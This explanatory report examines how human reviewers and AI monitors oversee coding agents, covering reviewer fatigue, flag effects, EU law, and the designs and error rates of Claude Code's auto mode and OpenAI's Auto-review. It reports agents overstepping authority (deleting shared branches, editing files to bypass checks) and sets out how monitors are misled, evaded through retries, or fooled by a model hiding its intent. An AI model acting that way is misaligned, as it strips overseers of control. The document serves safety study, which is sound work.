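Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The table shows how many of the 83 dangerous actions got through, either because the monitor didn't ask or because a tired reviewer approved them.

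| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through when the monitor always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula explains why asking about everything does worse. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer gives 80 actions (64% of the set) as much attention as about 52 perfect reviews, and all 125 actions as much as about 61. The last 45 reviews add only about nine perfect reviews' worth of attention. Most of those actions are safe, and reviewing them takes attention away from the dangerous ones. The monitor should ask about the riskiest actions first and stop when another question would take more from the other reviews than it adds.

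The 64% figure is unsuitable as a target. Two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the best share in ordinary work would be much lower. Turan also assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and presents the result as a reason to run a study with people.

The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks badly wrong next to Anthropic's 17%, but it matters less than it might seem. If reviewers were less reliable by the same proportion at every point, each policy would lose the same proportion of its catches, and the best share would stay the same. The best share depends on how steeply reliability falls. In Anthropic's study, refusals fell by about 70% over a session, which is not far from the 80% fall in the model. A more serious problem is that the model's reviewer never recovers, even after a break.

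An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan compares a monitor that refers 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with one that refers 26%, both with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. With the first monitor, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions has a 40% chance of success. With the second, the reviewer stays reliable until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 the attack succeeds about 80% of the time. Because referring fewer actions only delays the attack, it would also help to limit how many actions an agent can submit in one session.

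Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated ones. But if they disagree this much, an organization has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can measure reviewers' mistakes, and until it does, the outcome of an appeal depends on who reviews it.

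### Whether reviewing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents not only tires people but gradually makes them worse at it. Users have to check a lot of text while doing their own work, so they start approving things quickly. Because the agent now does most of the work, they get less practice and lose the skills they need to spot its errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983. Machines take over the routine work and leave people with the rare, difficult cases, which they are now badly prepared to handle.

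They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such plans, which are harder to review properly. A developer who used the testers' decisions in Anthropic's study as training labels would mark 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as acceptable.

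The evidence for these claims is uneven. Reports from Anthropic's testers directly support the decline within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts of their work. The predicted feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it in a deployed agent.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that users must authorize while it works. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points explain why the task is hard, but only repeated tests of the same reviewers could show whether they get worse from one month to the next.

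Some proposed remedies reduce the number of decisions a reviewer has to make. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, and software can check whatever doesn't require judgement. Other remedies protect reviewers' attention with compulsory breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Reviewers can preserve their skill by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. Organizations can also keep the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval, and drop productivity targets that reward speed.

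Another remedy is to make reviewers do more before they decide. A reviewer might have to record an opinion before seeing the system's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This is reasonable for a few important decisions, but someone who faces a hundred prompts a day would grow more fatigued and soon type "CCCC", as doctors in the Saudi hospitals did.

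Planted errors look like the most useful of these ideas. An organization occasionally inserts a known mistake and records whether the reviewer catches it, essentially as Anthropic's vendor did. Unlike approval rates, this measures performance directly, and it gives reviewers a reason to keep looking because errors are less rare. Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches half, though not from one who catches 80%. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance evaluations.

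### How flags influence reviewers

Flags affect which cases even an alert reviewer opens and what they expect to find. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured this on 23 Wikipedias between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning model scored edits by how likely they were to be damaging. In the list of recent changes, reviewers saw coloured marks on edits that scored above certain cutoffs. The editors who made those edits didn't see the marks.

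Like the Facebook study of deleted comments, this one compared cases just above each cutoff with cases just below it, and it found that the flag itself made reviewers more likely to revert an edit. Reviewers reverted between 5.5% and 5.8% of edits just below the cutoff for "maybe damaging", and about 17% of those just above it. At "likely damaging" the share rose from about 25% to about 47%, and at "very likely damaging" from about 73% to about 80%.

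Flags also changed whose edits reviewers reverted. People can edit Wikipedia without an account, and reviewers tend to treat the lack of one as a warning sign. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of the share of English Wikipedia edits reverted near two of the cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Editor | Just below, no flag | Just above, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
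| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |

When edits weren't flagged as "likely damaging", reviewers were more than twice as likely to revert those by people without accounts as those by account holders. When edits were flagged, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. The flags apparently helped reviewers notice bad edits by account holders they would otherwise have trusted.

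A second comparison showed the opposite effect. Flags made the treatment of account holders with and without a profile page less equal. Reviewers can see whether an account holder has created this page, as most committed editors do early on. At the "maybe damaging" cutoff, a flag raised the share of reverted edits from 4% to 7.4% for people with a page and from 5.6% to 18.1% for people without one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer several explanations, including the scoring model's own bias against editors without pages, but they can't tell from their data which are right.

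The additional reverts don't seem to have been less accurate. For editors without accounts, the share of reverts that a third person later undid fell slightly at the "likely damaging" cutoff, from 3.08% to 2.81%. This is mildly reassuring, but the third person may have seen the same flag and also trusted it, leaving a mistaken revert in place.

A sharp cutoff also means that two nearly identical edits get very different treatment. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest sorting edits by score instead, as the anti-vandalism tool Huggle does, so that reviewers start with the worst and work down. A team with limited time could then stop at any point, having already checked the most suspicious edits.

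### Learning from overrides

Reviewing overrides can improve the detector. If a reviewer agrees with the user, the flag was a false positive, and several similar ones may show that the detector's pattern is too broad or that the rule needs an exception. If the reviewer disagrees, the flag was correct but didn't persuade the user, so its wording may need work. Designers can also use reviewed cases near the cutoff to decide whether to move it.

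Reviewing only the overrides makes the flags look less precise than they are. In the worked example, 15.4% of flags are correct, but innocent users override more often, so the overrides come from 27 violators and 396 innocent users. A team that reviewed all 423 correctly would find that only 6.4% of those flags were right. It might then raise the cutoff and lose flags that had been stopping violations unnoticed. To avoid this, the site has to keep a sample of the drafts that people changed or abandoned, and tell users that it does.

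Reviewing every flag would correct the estimate of precision but wouldn't reveal false negatives. The detector in the example misses 10 violations among 9,415 unflagged actions, and the reviewers' records would be the same if it missed 500. Finding missed violations requires reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions as well, and the sample has to be large because violations are rare. A sample of 500 would contain none of the 10 more than half the time, and a team would need to check about 2,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team can reduce this work by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff and weighting the results, so that an action with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten.

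Anthropic's comparison of real sessions can mislead because it covers only flagged ones. The company used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. The classifier may prevent harm, but the shares also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each kind had 10,000 sessions, of which 6 were harmful and all 6 were flagged. If the system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 classifier sessions overall, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both kinds were equally dangerous. A random sample of all sessions would avoid this problem.

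Flags can also bias the data that developers use to correct the detector. If Wikipedia's developers trained a new model on reverts, it would learn that edits just above the old cutoff were about three times as likely to be bad as those just below, even though the main difference was that reviewers had seen a flag on the edits above it. The new model would partly reproduce the old one's mistakes. The existing model's developers reduced a related problem by having volunteers label edits in an interface that hid who had made them. Hiding the old flag and score from the people who label new examples would similarly reduce the bias from flags.

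A correction can also cause new errors, so developers need to test it on cases they didn't use to make it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised attacks to get past Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The test included only attacks, so it couldn't show whether the improved classifier also blocked more harmless actions.

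### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system at all. They must also be able to understand its abilities and limits, and to stop it safely with a button or something similar.

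Article 14 also requires providers to help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's suggestions. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this second check for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

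None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026. The listed uses include AI in education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the regulated products include medical devices and machinery. Software that flags suspected cheating in exams would be covered, but an ordinary forum's moderation tool probably wouldn't.

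Article 14 gives the power to override to the overseer, not the person whose conduct the system checks. For example, a teacher must be able to reject a cheating flag, but the article doesn't give the student that power. It also doesn't set a minimum for how often overseers must catch errors. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command but approved more than 86% of the dangerous ones.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the provision focuses on providers and pays too little attention to design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism fits the evidence from Anthropic's testers, who refused less often as the prompts accumulated. A provider can warn reviewers about automation bias, but the organization that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer must handle in a day.

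## How an AI monitor can block an agent and sometimes be wrong

The classifier that caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of human reviewers is part of Claude Code's auto mode. In this mode, a second AI model, the monitor, decides whether the agent's riskier actions may run. The agent can't override a flag, but the user can usually approve the action afterwards. However, auto mode exists so that users don't have to watch, so the agent needs a way to carry on after a mistaken flag.

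### From a request to a refusal

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a program, which can be stored on the programmer's own computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is meant to stop that command.

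File reads and searches run without any check because they change nothing, and so do edits inside the project folder because users can reverse them with version control. Narrow rules that the user wrote earlier, such as one that allows a particular test command, still apply. But auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as one that allows every command starting with "python".

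None of these exceptions covers the deletion, so it goes to the monitor. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter passes the command, the command runs at once. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The user didn't mention the server and may have meant only local branches, and the deletion is hard to reverse, so the monitor should refuse.

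The agent then receives the refusal, a reason, and an instruction to look for a safer path rather than work around the block. For example, it could delete only the local branches, or show the user the list and ask. By November 2026 the reason was usually just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", according to Anthropic's product documentation page *Permission modes*. That probably makes it harder for the agent to tell what would be acceptable.

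### The error rates from March 2026

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent overreaches when it tries to help but does more than the user authorized. Based on these figures, the second check removes about 95% of the filter's false positives, but also about 11% of its correct flags on overreaching actions.

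Whether the second look is worthwhile depends on the base rate of overreach, which Anthropic did not report. If 10 of every 10,000 actions overreached, the filter alone would stop about nine of them, along with 849 harmless actions. With the second look, the monitor would stop about eight overreaches and 40 harmless actions, so only about 17% of the actions it blocked would be overreaches. Missing one more overreach to avoid about 800 false blocks seems worthwhile for ordinary programming, but not for an action that could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

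The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. About 9 were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% corresponds to three or four misses, so the apparent increase in misses from the second look comes from only five or six actions.

The sample may also make the monitor look better than it is. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to detect. Anthropic also used this set to tune the filter. The 0.4% figure has much less statistical uncertainty, but all 10,000 actions came from Anthropic's own employees, whose projects and habits may be unusual.

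In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history. The monitor found apparent approval but didn't check whether it covered the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the monitor's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

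### Trying again after a refusal

If every block ended the session, even a false positive rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem. On average, 500 harmless actions would trigger two false blocks. Assuming that errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or 13.5%, so false blocks would cut short about 86.5% of sessions of that length. Half would have ended by the 173rd action, or by the eighth if the filter ran alone.

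Most sessions are probably much shorter than 500 actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, contained a block of any kind. If 0.4% of actions were blocked, sessions of about 26 actions would produce that share. But auto mode is meant for long tasks, which would be more likely to be interrupted by a block.

If the agent can continue after a false block, the usual harm is only one wasted attempt. In the earlier threshold formula, cutting the harm of a false block from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold for a hard block from 9% to 1%, so easy recovery is a reason to make the monitor more sensitive.

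The drawback is that an agent attempting something harmful can also try again. If the monitor missed 17% of attempts independently, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty would succeed 98% of the time. These figures are too high for an agent that repeats the same command, since the monitor will tend to give the same answer, but they may be about right for an agent that keeps finding different routes to the same result.

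Auto mode therefore limits the number of refusals. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses and asks the user about each action, as in manual mode. It resumes once the user approves one. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, chance alone would produce three false blocks in a row in only about one in 30,000 sessions of 500 harmless actions. When three blocks in a row do occur, either the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't do or the monitor is repeating a mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation, the usual cause is a repeated mistake, because the monitor often lacks information about which servers and services belong to the user. These errors aren't independent and cluster in fewer sessions, so the 86.5% estimate for the chance of at least one false block in a session is too high.

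The limit of twenty blocks can penalize long sessions. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 5,000 such actions would have twenty false blocks on average, so about half of sessions that long would reach the limit by chance.

In March 2026, Anthropic's auto mode ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. By November, it instead refused the action and let the agent keep working. Repeated false blocks therefore no longer end long jobs, but the limits also no longer cap how often an unattended agent can try blocked actions.

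### Why the monitor doesn't read the agent's explanations

The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages because an agent could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. Even an honest agent could mislead the monitor if it wrongly believed that a branch was its own and gave a convincing reason for deleting it.

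The monitor also doesn't get the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of files and web pages. These can contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to make an AI system follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address "for validation", and the agent follows it. The monitor never reads the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords to a stranger.

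The monitor doesn't receive the agent's messages or the results of its actions, so if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic tested a version that included both the messages and the results, and it did worse at catching overreaching actions. A version that read only the actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

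Anthropic has since started giving the monitor some facts that don't depend on the agent's account. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether any unsaved work exists and passes the result to the monitor.

Withholding explanations still allows a separate check of the agent's reasoning. Checking commands and checking reasoning can catch different failures, because a command may break a rule even if the agent hides its bad purpose, and the reasoning may reveal a bad purpose behind commands that look innocent.

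### Parts that only warn, and blocks that stay

Before the agent reads a web page or file, another detector scans the content for prompt injections. If something looks suspicious, the agent still gets the content, but with a note to be sceptical and return to the user's request. This is sensible because the detector will sometimes flag harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection, especially since the monitor still checks many of the actions that follow.

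Auto mode can also warn the main agent about work it delegates to helper agents. The monitor first checks the delegated task and can block it. This check matters because a helper treats the main agent's instruction as the user's request, so everything in it looks authorized. The monitor then checks each action the helper takes, and finally reviews the helper's whole record in case something the helper read has misled it. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a security warning at the top, because discarding the report would waste the work without undoing anything the helper had done.

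Both warnings are overridable checks with an agent as the user. Anthropic's error rates for the monitor don't show how often agents heed them.

At the other extreme, some blocks stay in place even if the user approves the action. Most of the monitor's rules are "soft", according to Anthropic's configuration guide, which means that a user can clear a block by describing the exact action. Telling the agent "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the message has to name the branch. "Hard" rules apply whatever the user says. The one built-in hard rule concerns sending private data to outsiders, and organizations can add their own. To carry out an action that a hard rule blocks, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

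The monitor typically errs by inferring consent that the user didn't give. A rule that applies regardless of consent prevents this error, but it also blocks some actions that users did request. That tradeoff seems right for leaks, because they can't be reversed.

Users can also add a restriction by typing an instruction such as "don't push" in the conversation. The monitor looks for such statements each time it checks an action, so a restriction can be lost if the software drops the message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anything that must not happen.

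### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar monitor. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders but can't reach the internet. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it has to ask for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent answers these requests in place of the user.

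In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex ran 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked permission for the other 720. The AI reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The main differences in design, partly from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, are these:

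| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor checks | Most commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
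| At the limit | The user decides about further actions | Codex ends the turn |

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gets much the same instruction as Claude Code. It must not work around the refusal, and it must stop and ask the user unless it can find a materially safer alternative. The user can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

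Auto-review counts only recent refusals, so false blocks don't accumulate over a long turn as they can in auto mode. But if every sixth request an agent made was harmful and refused, the agent would never reach either of Auto-review's limits. Auto mode would stop that agent at its twentieth refusal, if a user was there to ask.

Comparing OpenAI's error rates with Anthropic's isn't very informative, though one looks better and the other worse. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, but some of those refusals were probably right, since users approve things without reading them. Requests to leave the sandbox are also riskier than the average action. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overreaching actions, but OpenAI used synthetic cases, while Anthropic used real ones. The confidence interval around Anthropic's 17% miss rate also includes 9.7%.

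Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI lets the monitor read what the agent tells the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the monitor into approving commands. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox.

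### Stress tests with vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently soon after its launch and found far higher error rates. They wrote 128 tasks in which an agent had to delete branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to touch, and every task included similar things nearby that it wasn't allowed to touch.

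The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the key. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 19.8% of the permitted changes.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that the monitor never checked. The agent often couldn't find the proper command for removing a stored object, so it opened the file that listed the objects and deleted the entry there. Auto mode treated this as ordinary programming because the file was in the project folder. The designers had assumed that dangerous changes would come through commands. The agent used the tool that was available and wasn't trying to evade the monitor.

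Among the 160 changes that the monitor did check, it blocked 27 of the 91 overreaching ones (29.7%) and missed the other 64. It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted ones (31.9%), so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. The tasks used simulated tools and one agent model. Another AI model judged most of the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with it on 44. Still, the tasks closely resemble cases that Anthropic says auto mode should block. Anthropic gives the example of a vague request to clean up branches, and in the branch tasks the monitor missed 17 of 22 overreaching deletions.

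*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study, explains much of this result. It repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. The monitors missed 13 of 24 overreaching actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. These rates don't rank the monitors fairly, because each monitor judged its own agent's actions.

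Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor anything the agent had read mentioned. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, while the key allowed removing only the user's own. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and component, and resubmitted the same actions to the monitors.

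| Product | Overreaching actions missed, original request | With the rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Most of the failures in the stress test therefore came from missing information. When the request doesn't say whose files may be deleted, the monitor can't tell permitted deletions from forbidden ones, and changing the cutoff only trades one kind of error for the other. This doesn't entirely excuse the monitors, because Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorized. A monitor that followed this instruction strictly would have blocked both kinds of deletion until the user was more specific.

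Stating the rule helped the agents even more than the monitors. When all three agents redid the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted an overreaching action in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will often forget a restriction or not know that it matters, so it may be more realistic to have the agent ask a question such as "only your own files?"

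When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's monitor with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. However, the new model had refused every request for a second look, and Claude Code counts a missing answer as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of withholding command results from monitors, using one common procedure with several models. Even with the rule stated, the monitors missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. They missed 4% when they could also read the results of earlier commands, which showed who owned each job. Without a stated rule, seeing the results made little difference overall. Anthropic's test added the results and the agent's messages together, so it couldn't separate their effects. Giving the monitor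 a few facts that the software has looked up itself, as Claude Code now does for unsaved work, might provide most of the benefit of seeing the results, with less exposure to prompt injections.

Codex's monitor had a different weakness, which was that it could approve an action the user hadn't permitted if the expected harm was low. In one run with the rule stated, it rated 30 of the forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

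### Changes and objections since the launch

Anthropic has changed the rules as well as the model. In March, auto mode blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch because this skips review by colleagues. By November it allowed such pushes by default, presumably because so many people make them deliberately. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it missed 7% of Apollo Research's full set of attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, down from 12%.

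On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that AI-based protection is unpredictable by nature. He preferred a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict files and network connections. The later tests give his objection some support. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's monitor judge the same 24 overreaching actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

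When auto mode became the default in August, Willison accepted that it was better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He also wanted more independent evidence about prompt injections. Anthropic had commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against an OpenAI model with Auto-review.

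That test provides little evidence about how well auto mode's monitor works. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models, so there was almost nothing for the monitor to prevent. Without review, 19.03% succeeded against the OpenAI model, so Auto-review prevented far more attacks even though it did worse in the headline comparison. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

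Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Willison directly, but it partly agrees with him. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned users that the monitor might allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones, and recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic argues against relying on a sandbox alone because someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the user's own machine break the isolation. A sandbox also can't determine whether a user wanted a particular branch deleted from a server the agent is allowed to reach. A monitor can try to judge that, and a sandbox limits the damage when the monitor fails, so there is a good case for using both.

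Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described a security researcher's successful attack on auto mode. Willison agreed with a reader that it wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something harmful was running and tried to stop it, but the monitor blocked the command. The usual remedy for a false block is to look for another way, but in an emergency the damage continues while the agent looks.

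## Whether an agent or only a human may overrule the monitor

An agent that could overrule the monitor might have stopped the harmful program in the attack Willison described. But in Ji and colleagues' stress test, the same power could have let the agent make the five forbidden branch deletions that the monitor did catch.

Designers can let an agent respond in three ways when a monitor flags its action. With "log and proceed", the agent records a reason and carries out the flagged action, so the agent itself can overrule the monitor. With "find another way", the flagged action stays blocked, but the agent may look for a different action that serves the user's purpose. With "ask a human", the agent must wait for a person's approval.

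Products often combine these, as auto mode does. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test of how agents fail, return feedback and let the agent retry up to a set limit. After that, they permanently block the call and send a human the whole history. *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, lets users choose whether an agent that lacks a permission asks for it or suggests a workaround. It describes the combination of these two settings with permissions the user creates by hand as the most secure.

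### One deletion under each permission

Suppose the agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" tries to delete 14 branches from a server the user shares with colleagues, and the monitor flags the command. The flag is right if the user meant only the copies on their own computer and two of the branches contain a colleague's unfinished work. It is wrong if the user did mean the server and all 14 branches are listed for deletion in a project note that the agent has read but the monitor hasn't.

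| Permission | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log and proceed | The colleague's work disappears from the server, and the log shows what the agent deleted and why | The agent finishes the job at once |
| Find another way | The agent deletes only the local copies, or gives the user a list of the 14 branches | The old branches stay on the server until the user reads the list |
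| Ask a human | The user refuses, unless they approve without reading | The job waits for an answer, perhaps until morning |

The log helps only if someone reads it while the work can still be recovered. It would help more if the agent also had to record the latest version of each branch before deleting the branch, because a colleague could then find and restore that version.

"Find another way" has to mean an action with a different effect, because a different command that deletes the same 14 branches repeats the flagged action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around agents, recommends that a refusal name who or what refused, state that the action did not run and, for firm rules, forbid workarounds. The guide says a bare "denied" encourages retries, but lists as an open question whether models resubmit a refused action in another form.

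Sometimes a blocked agent has no other way to proceed, or can't find one. In a simulated driving task in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), agents with a guardrail that only refused dangerous actions were no more successful than agents without one, because the guardrail never suggested how to get out of danger.

How well a person decides depends on how clearly the question describes the action. A person can answer "Delete these 14 branches from the shared server? Two contain unfinished work" well in a few seconds. Someone shown "Allow this command?" and a line of code is more likely to give the kind of quick approval that Anthropic's testers gave.

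### How well the agent must tell flags apart

Whether "log and proceed" is better than "find another way" depends on how much more often the agent overrides false flags than correct ones. Let q be the monitor's precision, i the share of false flags that the agent overrides, and v the share of correct flags that it overrides. As before, L is the harm from a violation and K the harm from stopping an innocent action. Each flag then brings an expected benefit of (1 − q)iK from overrides and an expected harm of qvL. Letting the agent override is worthwhile if

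i/v > qL / ((1 − q)K)

In the earlier illustration of auto mode, the monitor blocked about eight overreaching actions and 40 harmless ones. If a violation is ten times as bad as a false block, the agent must override false flags at more than twice the rate it overrides correct ones, which seems achievable. But if the agent can usually recover from a false block with one wasted attempt, K falls to 0.1 and the required ratio rises to 20. An agent that overrode 90% of false flags could then override at most 4.5% of correct ones.

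The argument for letting agents override the monitor is weaker when they can find another way to do the task. It is strongest when a false block would end the task and a mistaken override would do little damage.

### Reasons to let agents override

An agent may have facts that the monitor lacks. It has read the project note, and it may have checked that nobody has changed the 14 branches for a year. Yang and colleagues found that a monitor that receives only a command and a job number may be unable to judge a job cancellation.

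But those facts can affect the decision even if the agent can't overrule the monitor. The agent could name the fact it relies on, and the software could check that fact for the monitor, as Claude Code already does for unsaved work. The project note is harder to use, because an attacker could have planted it.

False blocks can also waste a lot of work. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes three episodes in which software blocked an action that the user had clearly authorized and left no way forward. In a related case, a user had agreed to a delegated review, but the software rejected it because the agreement came through another task's output rather than directly from the user. Letting the agent vouch for the user would have prevented this, but an attacker could exploit that permission by planting a false agreement in a file.

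In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how unexplained blocks affect coding agents. They gave 12 agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then with limits on network access, files and administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so the agents saw only ordinary error messages when they hit one. Under the strictest limits, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%.

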